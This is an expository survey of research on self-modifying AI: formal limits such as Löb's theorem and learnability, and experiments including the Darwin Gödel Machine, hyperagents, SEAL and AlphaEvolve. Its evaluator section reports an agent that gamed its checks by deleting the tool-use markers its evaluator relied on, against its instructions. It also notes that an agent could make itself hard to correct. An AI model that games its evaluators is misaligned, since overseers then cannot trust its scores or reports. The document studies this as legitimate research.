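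The optimality theorem assumes that programmers can write the utility function formally and that the axioms are consistent. It seems to need the axioms to be true as well. A machine whose axioms overstated the speed of its memory chips could prove that a harmful rewrite would help.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever improve. If it never finds a suitable proof, it keeps its initial problem solver, however bad that is. Nobody knows how to prove that a change to a large neural network will raise its expected reward in the real world. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) observes that practical systems have given up on such proofs and use tests or statistical estimates instead. The Darwin Gödel Machine is one of these systems, despite its name.

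Schmidhuber's design still gives the best formal reason to think self-modification could be useful. The enormous constants in Hutter's program come from a proof searcher that can't change, whereas a Gödel machine could replace its searcher with a better one if it can prove that the new one is worth having. But the advantage is only in speed, because the machine's hardware follows fixed rules throughout and a fixed interpreter could run all its software.

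### What a self-rewriting system can't prove

Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits any system that acts only on proofs. Some rewrites may be useful but impossible to prove useful from a Gödel machine's axioms, so the machine will not make them.

No program can correctly judge every possible rewrite. For any program P, one can write a chess program Q that runs P first and then, only if P stops, plays brilliantly. Q is a good chess program if and only if P stops, so a test that judged every chess program correctly would also solve the halting problem. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that no procedure can decide, for all programs, whether a program reaches a given level of performance. This is less serious than it sounds, because a system doesn't have to judge every possible program, just as a chess programmer doesn't have to consider programs like Q. It can stick to changes that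 it knows how to analyse or test.

A subtler problem is whether a system can trust its successor. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove from a set of axioms, T, that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check each of the successor's future proofs, because a cleverer successor is meant to prove things the first AI hasn't thought of. The first AI therefore needs the general principle that if an action can be proved safe from T, then it is safe.

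A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. According to Löb's theorem, if T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true", then T can already prove S. Let S be "opening valve 7 is safe". An AI that could prove the principle for valve 7 could also prove that opening valve 7 is safe, without knowing anything about the valve, even if the valve was about to burst. So if T is consistent and strong enough for arithmetic, it can't prove the principle for every action.

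The first AI could get around this by using stronger axioms than its successor, because stronger axioms can prove that weaker ones are trustworthy. But each successor would then need weaker axioms than the one before, so an AI that started with a thousand levels of axioms would run out after a thousand generations. Perrier notes that Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who analysed the problem in 2014, also found a "procrastination paradox". Roughly, an AI that has to press a button at some point can put it off because it trusts its successor to press it. Every successor can reason the same way, so none of them ever presses it.

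A Gödel machine can run into Löb's obstacle when its new software would keep making changes based on the same axioms, because the value of the first change then depends on whether the later ones are good. A system that built a separate successor instead of modifying itself would have the same difficulty, so Löb's theorem gives no reason to prefer either approach.

Löb's theorem also doesn't rule out that a system could begin improving itself. People can't prove that their future judgement will be sound, but they still study in the hope of improving it. An AI could similarly rely on tests and probabilities. Genewein and colleagues mention logical induction, a 2016 method by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. In many cases, a logical inductor comes to treat its own later probabilities as reliable without a proof that they are right. The theorem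 is therefore an obstacle mainly for people who want certainty that a chain of AIs will stay safe.

### The introspection threshold

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann noticed that machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things can have descendants more complex than they are. He suggested that machines below some threshold of complexity would build machines simpler than themselves, but those above it could build machines as complex as themselves or more so. His example of a machine above the threshold carried a description of itself, which it both followed as instructions for building a new machine and copied.

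Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for self-improvement, which they call the "introspection threshold". Their central theorem concerns systems capable of "complete directed self-modification". Such a system can write any content in any part of its own source code while leaving everything else unchanged, and the new version can do the same. The theorem has two hypotheses:

- **Self-containment:** nobody and nothing outside the system supplies it with any of its own source code.
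- **Directedness:** the system itself computes every change, from its current code and any outside input, such as a reward. Random damage and edits by other people don't count.

Under these hypotheses, the system must be able to produce its own complete source code. The proof uses an edit that changes nothing, so the system's output must match its present code symbol for symbol. The system can't just keep its source code in storage, because a finite text can't contain a complete copy of itself as one of its parts. It needs a description of its main body and machinery that can expand the description into the full code.

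Programs that print themselves in this way are called quines, and they can be very short. This is one in the programming language Python:

`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The text in quotation marks is a template for the whole line. The last instruction prints the template with a copy of the template inserted in the gap, which gives the original line.

The theorem applies to fewer systems than the word "threshold" suggests. The proof treats every change as writing a complete new program. A program that edits its own memory directly can change one line without reproducing the others, and can leave itself unchanged by doing nothing. The requirement that a program be self-contained also excludes most real software. A coding agent can usually open the file that holds its scaffold, so it doesn't need to generate the text from within. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem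 doesn't cover systems that get their code from outside, though they regard such systems as dependent on external support rather than fully autonomous.

They conjecture more broadly that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it has this architecture from the start. They don't claim that a system above the threshold will keep getting better, which would depend on how it chose and tested its changes. They find no good evidence that current language models have full access to themselves, partly because a model's weights are far too large to fit into the text it can read at once. It's unclear how much this matters, since an engineer can improve a network without keeping all its weights in mind, and an AI presumably could too.

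Zhang and colleagues also prove a converse: a self-describing program of the right form could turn itself into any other program in a finite number of steps. A safety rule in its code therefore can't be completely secure, because some series of changes would remove it. The proof uses a program that accepts every change it considers, so it shows what such a program could become, not what it would choose to become. A guaranteed limit would have to come from outside the program, such as from hardware it can't write to.

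None of these results implies that a superintelligence must modify itself. The main theorem is about what a system needs to rewrite all of itself without outside help, and a superintelligence that its developers had trained and then frozen wouldn't have to do that.

### How much a system could gain at prediction

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that a system can't become much better at prediction just by modifying itself. If that's right, self-modification is a less promising route to superintelligence than many people think. He treats prediction as Bayesian inference, in which an agent gives each hypothesis H a prior probability and revises it in the light of data D:

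P(H | D) = P(D | H) · P(H) / P(D)

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. After three heads in a row, the probability that it has two heads is 8/9. An agent that gets this answer can't improve on it by rewriting its code, only by tossing the coin again.

Benthall considers four ways an agent could get better at prediction. It could calculate more accurately, but it can't do better than the exact answer. It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It could change its prior, but without data it has no intelligent way to choose a new one. Finally, it could get better data, which might help without limit but requires interacting with the outside world.

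He also changes Bostrom's formula for the growth of intelligence. Bostrom gets exponential growth by holding recalcitrance constant, but Benthall lets it rise with the system's intelligence, I:

rate of growth = (a · I + b) / (c · I + d)

As I gets larger, this approaches the constant a/c, so intelligence then grows at a steady rate and there is no explosion. Recalcitrance might rise in this way if a system made the easy improvements first, but Benthall doesn't show that it would, and he says that his argument isn't decisive.

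In a LessWrong forum discussion named after the paper *Don't Fear the Reaper*, one reader pointed out that a limit on improvement isn't much comfort if it is far above human intelligence. Another argued that reasoning is more than applying Bayes' theorem, because the hard part is finding good approximations when memory and data are scarce. The same reader added that a system with internet access would have more data than it could process.

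These are good replies. The coin example makes inference look easy because it has only two hypotheses. A thousand yes-or-no unknowns have 2^1000 combinations, and no computer could check them one by one to find the exact answer. A better way of approximating that answer can then improve results enormously with the same hardware and data. Benthall is right that a system can't infer facts it has no evidence for, but he hasn't shown that present systems, or people, are near the limit of what they could infer from the evidence they have.

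### When changing itself makes a system worse at learning

In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) work out when a system that keeps changing itself to improve its results can lose the ability to learn.

The main example is a program that learns to label points on a line as plus or minus, using the sign of a polynomial. With a polynomial of degree d, it can match any labelling of d + 1 points. With degree 9, it can label ten examples correctly even if someone chose the labels by tossing a coin, so its perfect score is no evidence that it has learned anything. If the program may raise the degree whenever this improves its score, each change looks sensible, but together the changes can leave it with rules that fit every past example and are useless for new ones.

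The usual measure of this flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. Here it is d + 1. The theorem concerns all the rules a system could reach by modifying itself. If their combined VC dimension is finite, there is a number of examples that will probably bring the system close to the best of those rules, whatever the source of the data. If it is infinite, no number of examples is enough for every source.

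Wang and colleagues also propose a safeguard. The system accepts a change only if the new version does better on separate test data by a set margin and its rules stay within a family whose size was capped in advance. With high probability, each accepted change then reduces the true error rate by at least some amount τ, which limits the number of changes. If the system starts with an error rate of 30%, the best achievable rate is 10% and τ is one percentage point, it can accept at most 20 changes.

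The safeguard works only if the system can't weaken it, so either the code that approves changes must stay fixed or something else must check changes to that code. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this to AI safety, arguing that human feedback and other controls give incomplete protection if an agent is free to change what it can represent, how it learns and which changes it accepts, because the agent could make itself hard to correct.

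However, a system that loses the guarantee may still learn. The guarantee has to hold for every possible source of data, and real-world data is probably easier to learn from than the worst case. Large neural networks often do well on new examples even though they can memorise random labels. The theorem also isn't specific to self-modification, since human developers who kept enlarging a model until it passed a test would run the same risk. It gives a self-modifying system a reason to keep something fixed, but it doesn't show that such systems are better or worse than others.

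The paper also extends the simulation argument to learning. A problem that is learnable on one universal machine is learnable on any other with about the same number of examples, though the computation may take longer. But moving the learner to a machine with a fixed, finite memory can make a learnable problem unlearnable.

### Whether a system that changes itself stays the same system

Perrier's argument that strong self-modification may undermine a system's identity represents the system's possible states as vectors. It uses three operators, which are rules for turning vectors into other vectors:

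- The update operator, U, changes the system.
- The difference operator, D, gives each of the system's parts its own label, so that they can be told apart.
- The self-representation operator, R, produces the system's picture of itself. It combines D with operators that the update leaves undisturbed.

Two operators commute if it doesn't matter which comes first. The commutator [U, D] = UD − DU measures the difference that the order makes, and it is zero if they commute. Perrier's theorem says that

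[U, R] = Σ A_j [U, D] B_j

for some operators A_j and B_j. Every term on the right contains [U, D], so an update that disturbs the system's way of telling its parts apart normally disturbs its picture of itself too. The exceptions occur when the terms cancel. If a system labels its two parts +1 and −1 and its self-picture uses only the squares of the labels, swapping the parts leaves the picture as it was.

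Perrier represents a test of identity as a projector, an operator that keeps the part of a state that passes the test and removes the rest. An update can't turn a system that passes into one that fails if the projector commutes with U. In strong self-modification, U commutes with none of the projectors for the individual parts that D labels. Perrier infers that no unconditional test of identity is then available "in general".

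A small example, which isn't Perrier's, shows how much depends on those two words. Imagine an AI with four possible states:

| State | Goal | Version of the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | Old |
| 2 | Original | New |
| 3 | Different | Old |
| 4 | Different | New |

D labels the four states 1 to 4, and R can be D. The update swaps state 1 with state 2 and state 3 with state 4, so it changes the code but not the goal. The next table compares two tests, "is it in state 1?" and "is it in state 1 or 2?". A dash means that the test removed the state.

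| Starting state | Update, then test for 1 | Test for 1, then update | Update, then test for 1 or 2 | Test for 1 or 2, then update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | – | – | – | – |
| 4 | – | – | – | – |

The order matters for each of the tests for states 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the system meets Perrier's definition of strong self-modification. But it makes no difference to the test for "1 or 2", which checks whether the AI still has its original goal. That test also commutes with D and R, so it is an unconditional test of identity by Perrier's definition. The AI still passes it even though its state changes at every update.

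Perrier could reply that a maximally adaptive system must be able to make every kind of update, including one that swaps states 2 and 3 and so changes the goal. If both kinds of update are possible, no test that separates some of the four states from the others survives every update. This reply works for the example, but it needs a much stronger premise than the definition of strong self-modification. It also concerns only what the system could do, and an AI that could change its goal but never did would keep passing the test.

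The formal condition is also very easy to meet. A traffic light that cycles through green, amber and red meets it if the three colours are its parts and D labels them, because each update moves the light out of the colour it was in. No test that picks out only one or two of the colours commutes with the update, so by Perrier's definition the light has no unconditional identity, even though it is clearly the same traffic light throughout. The light has no model of itself, but the mathematics doesn't distinguish a real self-model from any other operator built out of D.

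Perrier may still be right that if a system rewrote its goals, memories and way of recognising itself, we would be unsure whether it was the same system. That would be a serious problem for anyone relying on promises it had made or safety tests it had passed. The system could still be superintelligent, because Bostrom's definition doesn't require a superintelligence to remain the same individual.

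## Experiments with systems that change themselves

Researchers have built systems that change themselves, test the result and keep the changes that work. Most of these systems change only their scaffold, and all of them leave something fixed. It is often unclear how much of the improvement comes from self-modification and how much from the computing power it uses.

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

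In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold, and replaced the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests. The agent can change its tools, its prompts and the order of its steps, but not the language model's weights, the tests or the procedure for choosing which versions to develop further. The tests come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, and Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages.

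The system starts with one simple agent and goes through this cycle 80 times:

1. **It chooses a parent** from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n), where α is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solved 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that solved 30% and has none gets 0.12. Neglected agents therefore get a turn even if they aren't the best.
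2. **It proposes a change.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and describes one general improvement, written like a request to a programmer.
3. **The parent makes the change** in a copy of its own code. This copy is the child.
4. **It tests the child** on 10 tasks, and on 50 more if the child can still edit code. On SWE-bench, the most promising children face another 140.
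5. **It archives the child** if the child can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

In one cycle, the parent agent had an editing tool that could only overwrite whole files. Its child had a tool that swapped one exact piece of text for another, and made no change if the text was missing or appeared more than once. Many later agents built on this change. Some apparent failures kept in the archive also proved useful, since two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their parents.

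The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench. On Polyglot, it rose from 14% to 38% for the 50 tasks used during the run and from 14.2% to 30.7% for the full benchmark. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The cost may not remain an obstacle, since Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, the same run would cost under $100 after four years.

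The initial agent was deliberately simple, so a large improvement was easier than it sounds. In October 2024 Anthropic had reported 49% on the full SWE-bench Verified with the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a hand-written scaffold. That scaffold had two tools, one of which also edited files by replacing exact text. The task sets differ, but self-modification seems to have brought the agent to roughly the level human engineers had already reached by writing the scaffold themselves.

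### What the agent gained by changing itself

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed, which is the closest the experiment comes to testing whether self-modification produced the results.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent, before any changes | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| The initial agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
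| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive: the latest working agent is always the parent | 23% | 14% |

In one version of the system, the initial agent makes every change. This version still redesigns scaffolds and keeps the results, but the agent editing the code never improves. It achieved about 60% of the full system's gain on each benchmark, so most of the gain didn't require the agent making the changes to get better at making them.

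The remaining 40% may come from recursive self-improvement. In the full system, 51% of the children could still edit code, compared with 33% when the initial agent made every change, which suggests that later agents had become better at modifying themselves. But the full system cost $22,000 to run, against about $10,000 for the other version. Some of its lead may come from the extra spending, because better agents tended to use more computing power on each task.

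None of these versions keeps the original scaffold and spends the whole budget on more attempts at each task. That approach could be a strong competitor. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues gave a fixed model 250 attempts at each problem in another part of SWE-bench, and the share it solved at least once rose from 15.9% to 56%. However, the benchmark's tests identified the successful attempts, and a programmer with a new bug usually has no such tests. Extra attempts also cost money on every task, whereas developing a better scaffold is a one-time expense.

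Changing the model can matter more than changing the scaffold. On Polyglot, Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran their system with OpenAI's o3-mini solving the test tasks. When they put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the initial scaffold instead, it solved 35.6% of the tasks, more than o3-mini solved after all 80 rounds. The improved scaffold raised Claude's score only slightly, to 36.8%. On SWE-bench, however, the same model solved 19% of the tasks in the initial scaffold and 59.5% in the improved one. A self-written scaffold can therefore help a lot or hardly at all, depending on the task and the model.

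### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that changing its own code is a coding task. An agent that got better at writing poetry, for example, wouldn't get better at rewriting itself. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this restriction. A hyperagent has a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies both the task agent and itself. The researchers kept the model, tasks, scoring, number of rounds and choice of parents fixed.

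The researchers tested hyperagents on coding, on predicting whether conferences had accepted papers, and on writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. Their score on the full Polyglot coding benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The next table gives the median test scores for the other two tasks from five runs of 100 rounds. A run used about 84 million tokens.

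| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0 | 0.06 |
| Full system | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| The meta agent never changes | 0 | 0.21 |
| No archive | 0 | 0.12 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.59 | 0.35 |

The column for paper decisions makes self-modification look more powerful than it is. The initial agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, which a programmer could have fixed in minutes. A later version that accepted 99% of papers got 49% right, so it is fairer to compare the 71% score with about 50% than with zero. The robot scores are better evidence that changing the meta agent helps, though some of that gain also came from fixing code that wouldn't run. The full system's lead over the version adapted by hand isn't statistically significant on either task.

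Another experiment tested whether the meta agents had become better at making improvements in general. The researchers had hyperagents from the earlier runs grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, a task they had never seen. The meta agents had 50 rounds to improve the task agents but could no longer change themselves.

| What came from the earlier runs | Median improvement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
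| The task agent only | 0.10 |
| The meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

This is some of the best evidence that a system can get better at improving things, because the meta agent carried nearly all of the benefit over to a new subject. The additions it wrote for itself included a log of scores and a memory for plans. After noting that its last change had made the task agent accept 94% of papers, it wrote stricter criteria.

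However, the grading task also began with a formatting failure, so part of the meta agent's advantage may have been skill at fixing such problems. Experience gave the meta agents an early advantage, but it shrank with time. When the researchers let the whole system keep modifying itself for 200 rounds, hyperagents from earlier runs reached 0.64 and new ones 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance, so experience did not clearly raise the score they could eventually reach.

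Letting hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents helped less. Starting from random choice, they invented more sensible rules and reached an average score of 0.49, compared with 0.43 for random choice and 0.53 for the human-written rule. These differences weren't statistically significant either.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that improvement levels off within a few hundred rounds, perhaps because the tasks and scoring never change. They don't claim to have shown unlimited or accelerating improvement. Their comparisons have the same weakness as the earlier ones, because they count rounds rather than computing power, and an evolved agent may use more computing power in each round.

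### The missing comparison with a fixed system

According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), a fair test of two methods of improvement would start both from the same agent and give them the same resources and the same evaluation. Resources used to find and check changes should count toward each method's limit. A stronger agent at the end doesn't show which part of the process made it stronger.

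Several recent systems come closer to this standard or make it easier to meet. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) compares methods for evolving hyperagents after they have used the same number of tokens. Ren and colleagues describe the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses a parent by its descendants' performance rather than its own score. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) reports better results on Polyglot than earlier systems of this type, with less computing time and money. These studies mainly compare ways of self-modifying, so they can show which way is best without showing that an agent needs to modify itself at all. Nobody appears to have published a large comparison between a self-modifying agent and a fixed one that uses the same resources for thinking, attempts and checking.

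*Organon* (2026) illustrates why a self-modifying system should be compared with a fixed one. Its agent searches for better solutions to scientific and programming problems and can revise how it organises the search. In seven runs, all of the progress came after the agent's first revision. This doesn't show that self-modification was necessary, because the first revision usually came after about four attempts and never after more than eight. A fixed system might also have made no progress in its first four attempts and plenty in the next hundred.

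Some of *Organon*'s other runs are more informative. In one, the agent had to pack circles into a space and made almost no progress in 17 attempts. It then began giving its best arrangement to the models that proposed new ones, and progress resumed. The timing suggests that this change helped, though a human programmer could also have made it.

### SEAL changes its own weights

SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), changes the model's weights instead of its scaffold. The model writes its own training material and, in one experiment, also chooses settings such as the learning rate. Its architecture, the basic training method and the test questions stay fixed.

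In the main experiment, the model reads a passage and writes notes on what follows from it. An ordinary training procedure adjusts the model's weights using the passage and the notes, and the updated model then answers questions without seeing the passage. The researchers reward notes that lead to better answers, so over several rounds the model learns to write notes that are more useful for training.

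| Training material | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's notes, before it learned to write better ones | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's notes after SEAL's training | 47.0% |

SEAL taught a fairly small model to write better study notes, and its notes became slightly more useful than a much larger model's. But the larger model's notes worked almost as well, which counts against the view that a system must write its own updates.

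In a second experiment, a small model chose how to train itself on a few examples, then tried to solve visual puzzles. Its success rate was 72.5%, compared with 20% before it learned to choose well. The test had only eight puzzles, and the researchers had picked ones that the model could solve with the right training, so the result shows little about puzzles in general.

SEAL also became worse at answering questions about earlier passages as the researchers trained it on new ones. People don't normally forget one book so quickly after reading another. Judging each set of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds, because the procedure has to train the model and then question it. That is manageable for a small model and a short passage, but it would be very expensive for a leading model learning a whole profession.

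### AlphaEvolve and the models it runs on

AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, uses Google's Gemini models to improve programs rather than the system itself. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes a second program that scores the results. The models then propose edits, and the system saves the best programs as examples for later prompts. The system can also revise some of the instructions in those prompts, but the models' weights and the scoring program don't change during a run.

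The team tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. One improvement was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. When the team removed the saved programs or used only a small language model, results on two test problems got worse. Scoring one candidate could take around 100 hours of computing time, although the system could spread the work over many machines.

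AlphaEvolve also helped to improve the models it depends on. It found a 23% faster way to carry out an operation used in training Gemini, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The overall saving was small because the operation takes up only about a twentieth of the training time. This is a real feedback loop, but a weak one, since it made new models faster to train but not more capable. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that each cycle takes months. If every cycle took three months and cut training time by another 1%, halving the training time would take about 17 years. Later cycles might save much more, but the experiment doesn't guarantee that.

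AlphaEvolve is closer to successor design than to self-modification, because Google used its discoveries in later models. It is also the clearest case here of a system surpassing the best human results, and it did so without rewriting its own weights or search code.

### When models learn from their own output

A system that modified its weights for years would probably have to learn from a lot of its own output, which can make a model steadily worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

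The main cause is that rare things disappear. If one sentence in a hundred mentions a certain bird, a sample of 100 sentences has a 37% chance of leaving it out. A model that learns only from that sample won't mention the bird, so no later model can learn about it. Each generation also adds its own errors, which the next generation learns as facts.

Developers can largely avoid this by keeping the original data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues analysed a simple statistical model in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). If each generation's data replaces the last, the error after n generations is about n times the error after the first. If developers also keep all the earlier data, the error never exceeds about 1.6 times (π²/6) the error after the first. So collapse doesn't rule out self-improvement in general, though avoiding it doesn't by itself make a model better than its original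 data.

AlphaZero could learn from its own games without getting worse because the rules of chess determined who had won. Most subjects have no such check. R-Zero, a 2025 system by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, trains a model in mathematics without an outside check on its answers. One copy of the model invents problems and another answers each of them several times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. As the problems got harder over three rounds, the share of these answers that were correct, as judged by a stronger model, fell from 79% to 63%, so the system was training on more of its own mistakes.

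### Why everything depends on the evaluator

If the evaluator mistakes a harmful change for an improvement, the system will keep the change and may build on it for many rounds.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes reported running tests that it had not run. The scaffold wrote markers whenever the model really used a tool, so the evaluator counted any markers in the model's own text as made-up tool use. After two modifications, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers from the scaffold, although its instructions prohibited this. The evaluator could no longer detect made-up tool use, but the model could still produce it.

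The agent couldn't see the checking code, and the researchers found that cheating was more common when that code was visible. Hiding or locking the evaluator therefore helps but is not enough, because the information the evaluator relies on must also be out of the system's reach. This becomes harder as a system gains more control over its own code.

Perrier similarly argues that a modification counts as a change to the same system only relative to something it leaves unchanged. Improvement also has to be judged against something that stays fixed. If a system can rewrite its own test, a higher score may mean only that the test has become easier. People can sensibly revise their standards, as when a school replaces a bad exam, but they need a reason other than higher scores to think the new standard is better.

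Reliable evaluation is also expensive. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. If the agent solves half of them, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points, so a real five-point improvement could easily look like a decline. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 2,500 tasks and cost nearly $15,000 per agent. As a system gets better, its improvements are likely to get smaller and cost more to detect.

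Some researchers are looking for ways to evaluate changes with less testing. Fu and colleagues say that testing candidate changes was the main bottleneck in earlier systems, which ran each modified agent on a set of benchmark tasks. In their system, a language model compares pairs of changes and picks the better one, and only the most promising changes go through the benchmark tests. The comparisons give each change a strength s, and a change of strength s₁ beats one of strength s₂ with probability e^(s₁)/(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)). *SelfSearch* (2026) revises agents using records of their earlier attempts to modify themselves, without using task scores during the search. Such records can reveal that a tool keeps failing, but are less likely to reveal that an agent has become worse at a job it hasn't tried.

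Abilities beyond the human level are even harder to evaluate. The hyperagents' scores for judging papers and grading mathematics measured agreement with people, so an agent with better judgement than the experts would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. SWE-bench and Polyglot contain problems that people have already solved, and an agent can't score more than 100%. Steady progress on these benchmarks therefore can't show that the gains would continue past human ability.

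AlphaEvolve could go further because its results can be scored by counting multiplications or timing a program, which doesn't require knowing the best possible answer. Many problems in mathematics and engineering have similar measures, but such measures are much scarcer in politics, history or medicine, where results may take decades to appear and people disagree about what counts as success. A system could become superhuman at every task that has a quick, reliable score and still be far from superintelligence as Bostrom defines it.

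This limit also applies to designing a successor. Developers who train a new model, or an AI that designs one, still have to find out whether it is better than the last. A poor evaluator therefore hinders every kind of automated improvement, whether a system modifies itself or builds a separate one.

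## What the record of AI progress shows on both questions

How researchers score AI systems also affects how sudden progress looks. Since 2022 they have argued over whether language models gain some abilities abruptly as developers make them larger. If models do, a large enough difference in degree can become a difference in kind. AI has made its progress so far without systems that redesign themselves.

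### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. The idea comes from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. In a typical case, models do no better than guessing while their training computation grows a hundredfold or more, and then the next model does much better. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, for example, got almost no three-digit sums right until they had about 13 billion weights.

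In another test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which was about three times as large and had a broadly similar design, then did better than chance, so scaling up was enough, at least for that test.

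Some techniques also help only large models. Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering a maths problem didn't help until the model had around 100 billion weights. But these thresholds can change. One team found that training on written instructions worsened the performance of models with 8 billion weights or fewer, but another team soon got it to work on small models of a different design.

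### How a scoring rule can create a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has 20 steps that must all be right, and a model gets each step right independently with probability p. It then completes the task with probability p^20.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of getting all 20 right |
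|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.85 | 3 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12.2% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 35.8% |

The model improves steadily, making one fewer mistake in each row, but most of the rise in its success rate, from about 1% to 36%, comes in the last row. A small test exaggerates the effect. With only 50 problems, a model that succeeds 1.2% of the time has a better than even chance of scoring zero, which would make the ability look absent.

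Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models doing four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. When they counted how many symbols of each answer were wrong, the jump disappeared and the models improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more problems, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of earlier reports of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, relied on one of two all-or-nothing scores. Finally, they produced apparent emergent abilities in image-processing networks just by choosing a strict score.

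This is strong evidence that many of the reported jumps depended on the scoring. The team had access to only four sizes of GPT-3 model, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next. A jump between those two might have looked gradual if there had been models in between. The researchers acknowledge that the formula is only approximate, because mistakes aren't independent.

"Mirage" is a slightly misleading word, though, because strict scores often measure what people care about. A proof with one false step is invalid, and an accountant who gets 19 of 20 entries right still has the wrong total. If a model's accuracy per step rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the longest task it can complete half the time grows from about 3 steps to about 13, and at 0.99 it reaches about 69. Small gains in reliability can therefore make a practical difference.

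### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Smooth scores can mislead too. Schaeffer and colleagues made some jumps disappear by switching to the Brier score, which for a question with two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability a model gives to the right answer, so lower scores are better. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that this score can improve even when a model has learned nothing about the questions. For example, if the right answer is A half the time, a model that always gives A a probability of 90% scores 0.41 on average, and one that always gives both options 50% scores 0.25. A series of models that moved gradually from 90% to 50% would show smooth progress, although none of them would do better than guessing.

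The same paper compares models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On some tasks, models do no better than guessing until their predictions reach a certain quality. The turning point remains when the researchers use continuous scores, which suggests that some thresholds are not just a result of how the tests are scored.

Another objection is that the supposed abilities are all one ability. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a study by Lu and colleagues, who attribute them to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt). That may be right, but in-context learning itself seems to appear abruptly.

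The evidence comes from a 2022 study by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes. A transformer contains many components called attention heads, which let it use earlier parts of a text. Some become "induction heads". If the text contains "A B C" and later "A B", an induction head finds the earlier "A B" and leads the model to predict C. In the models studied, these heads formed during a short period, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training.

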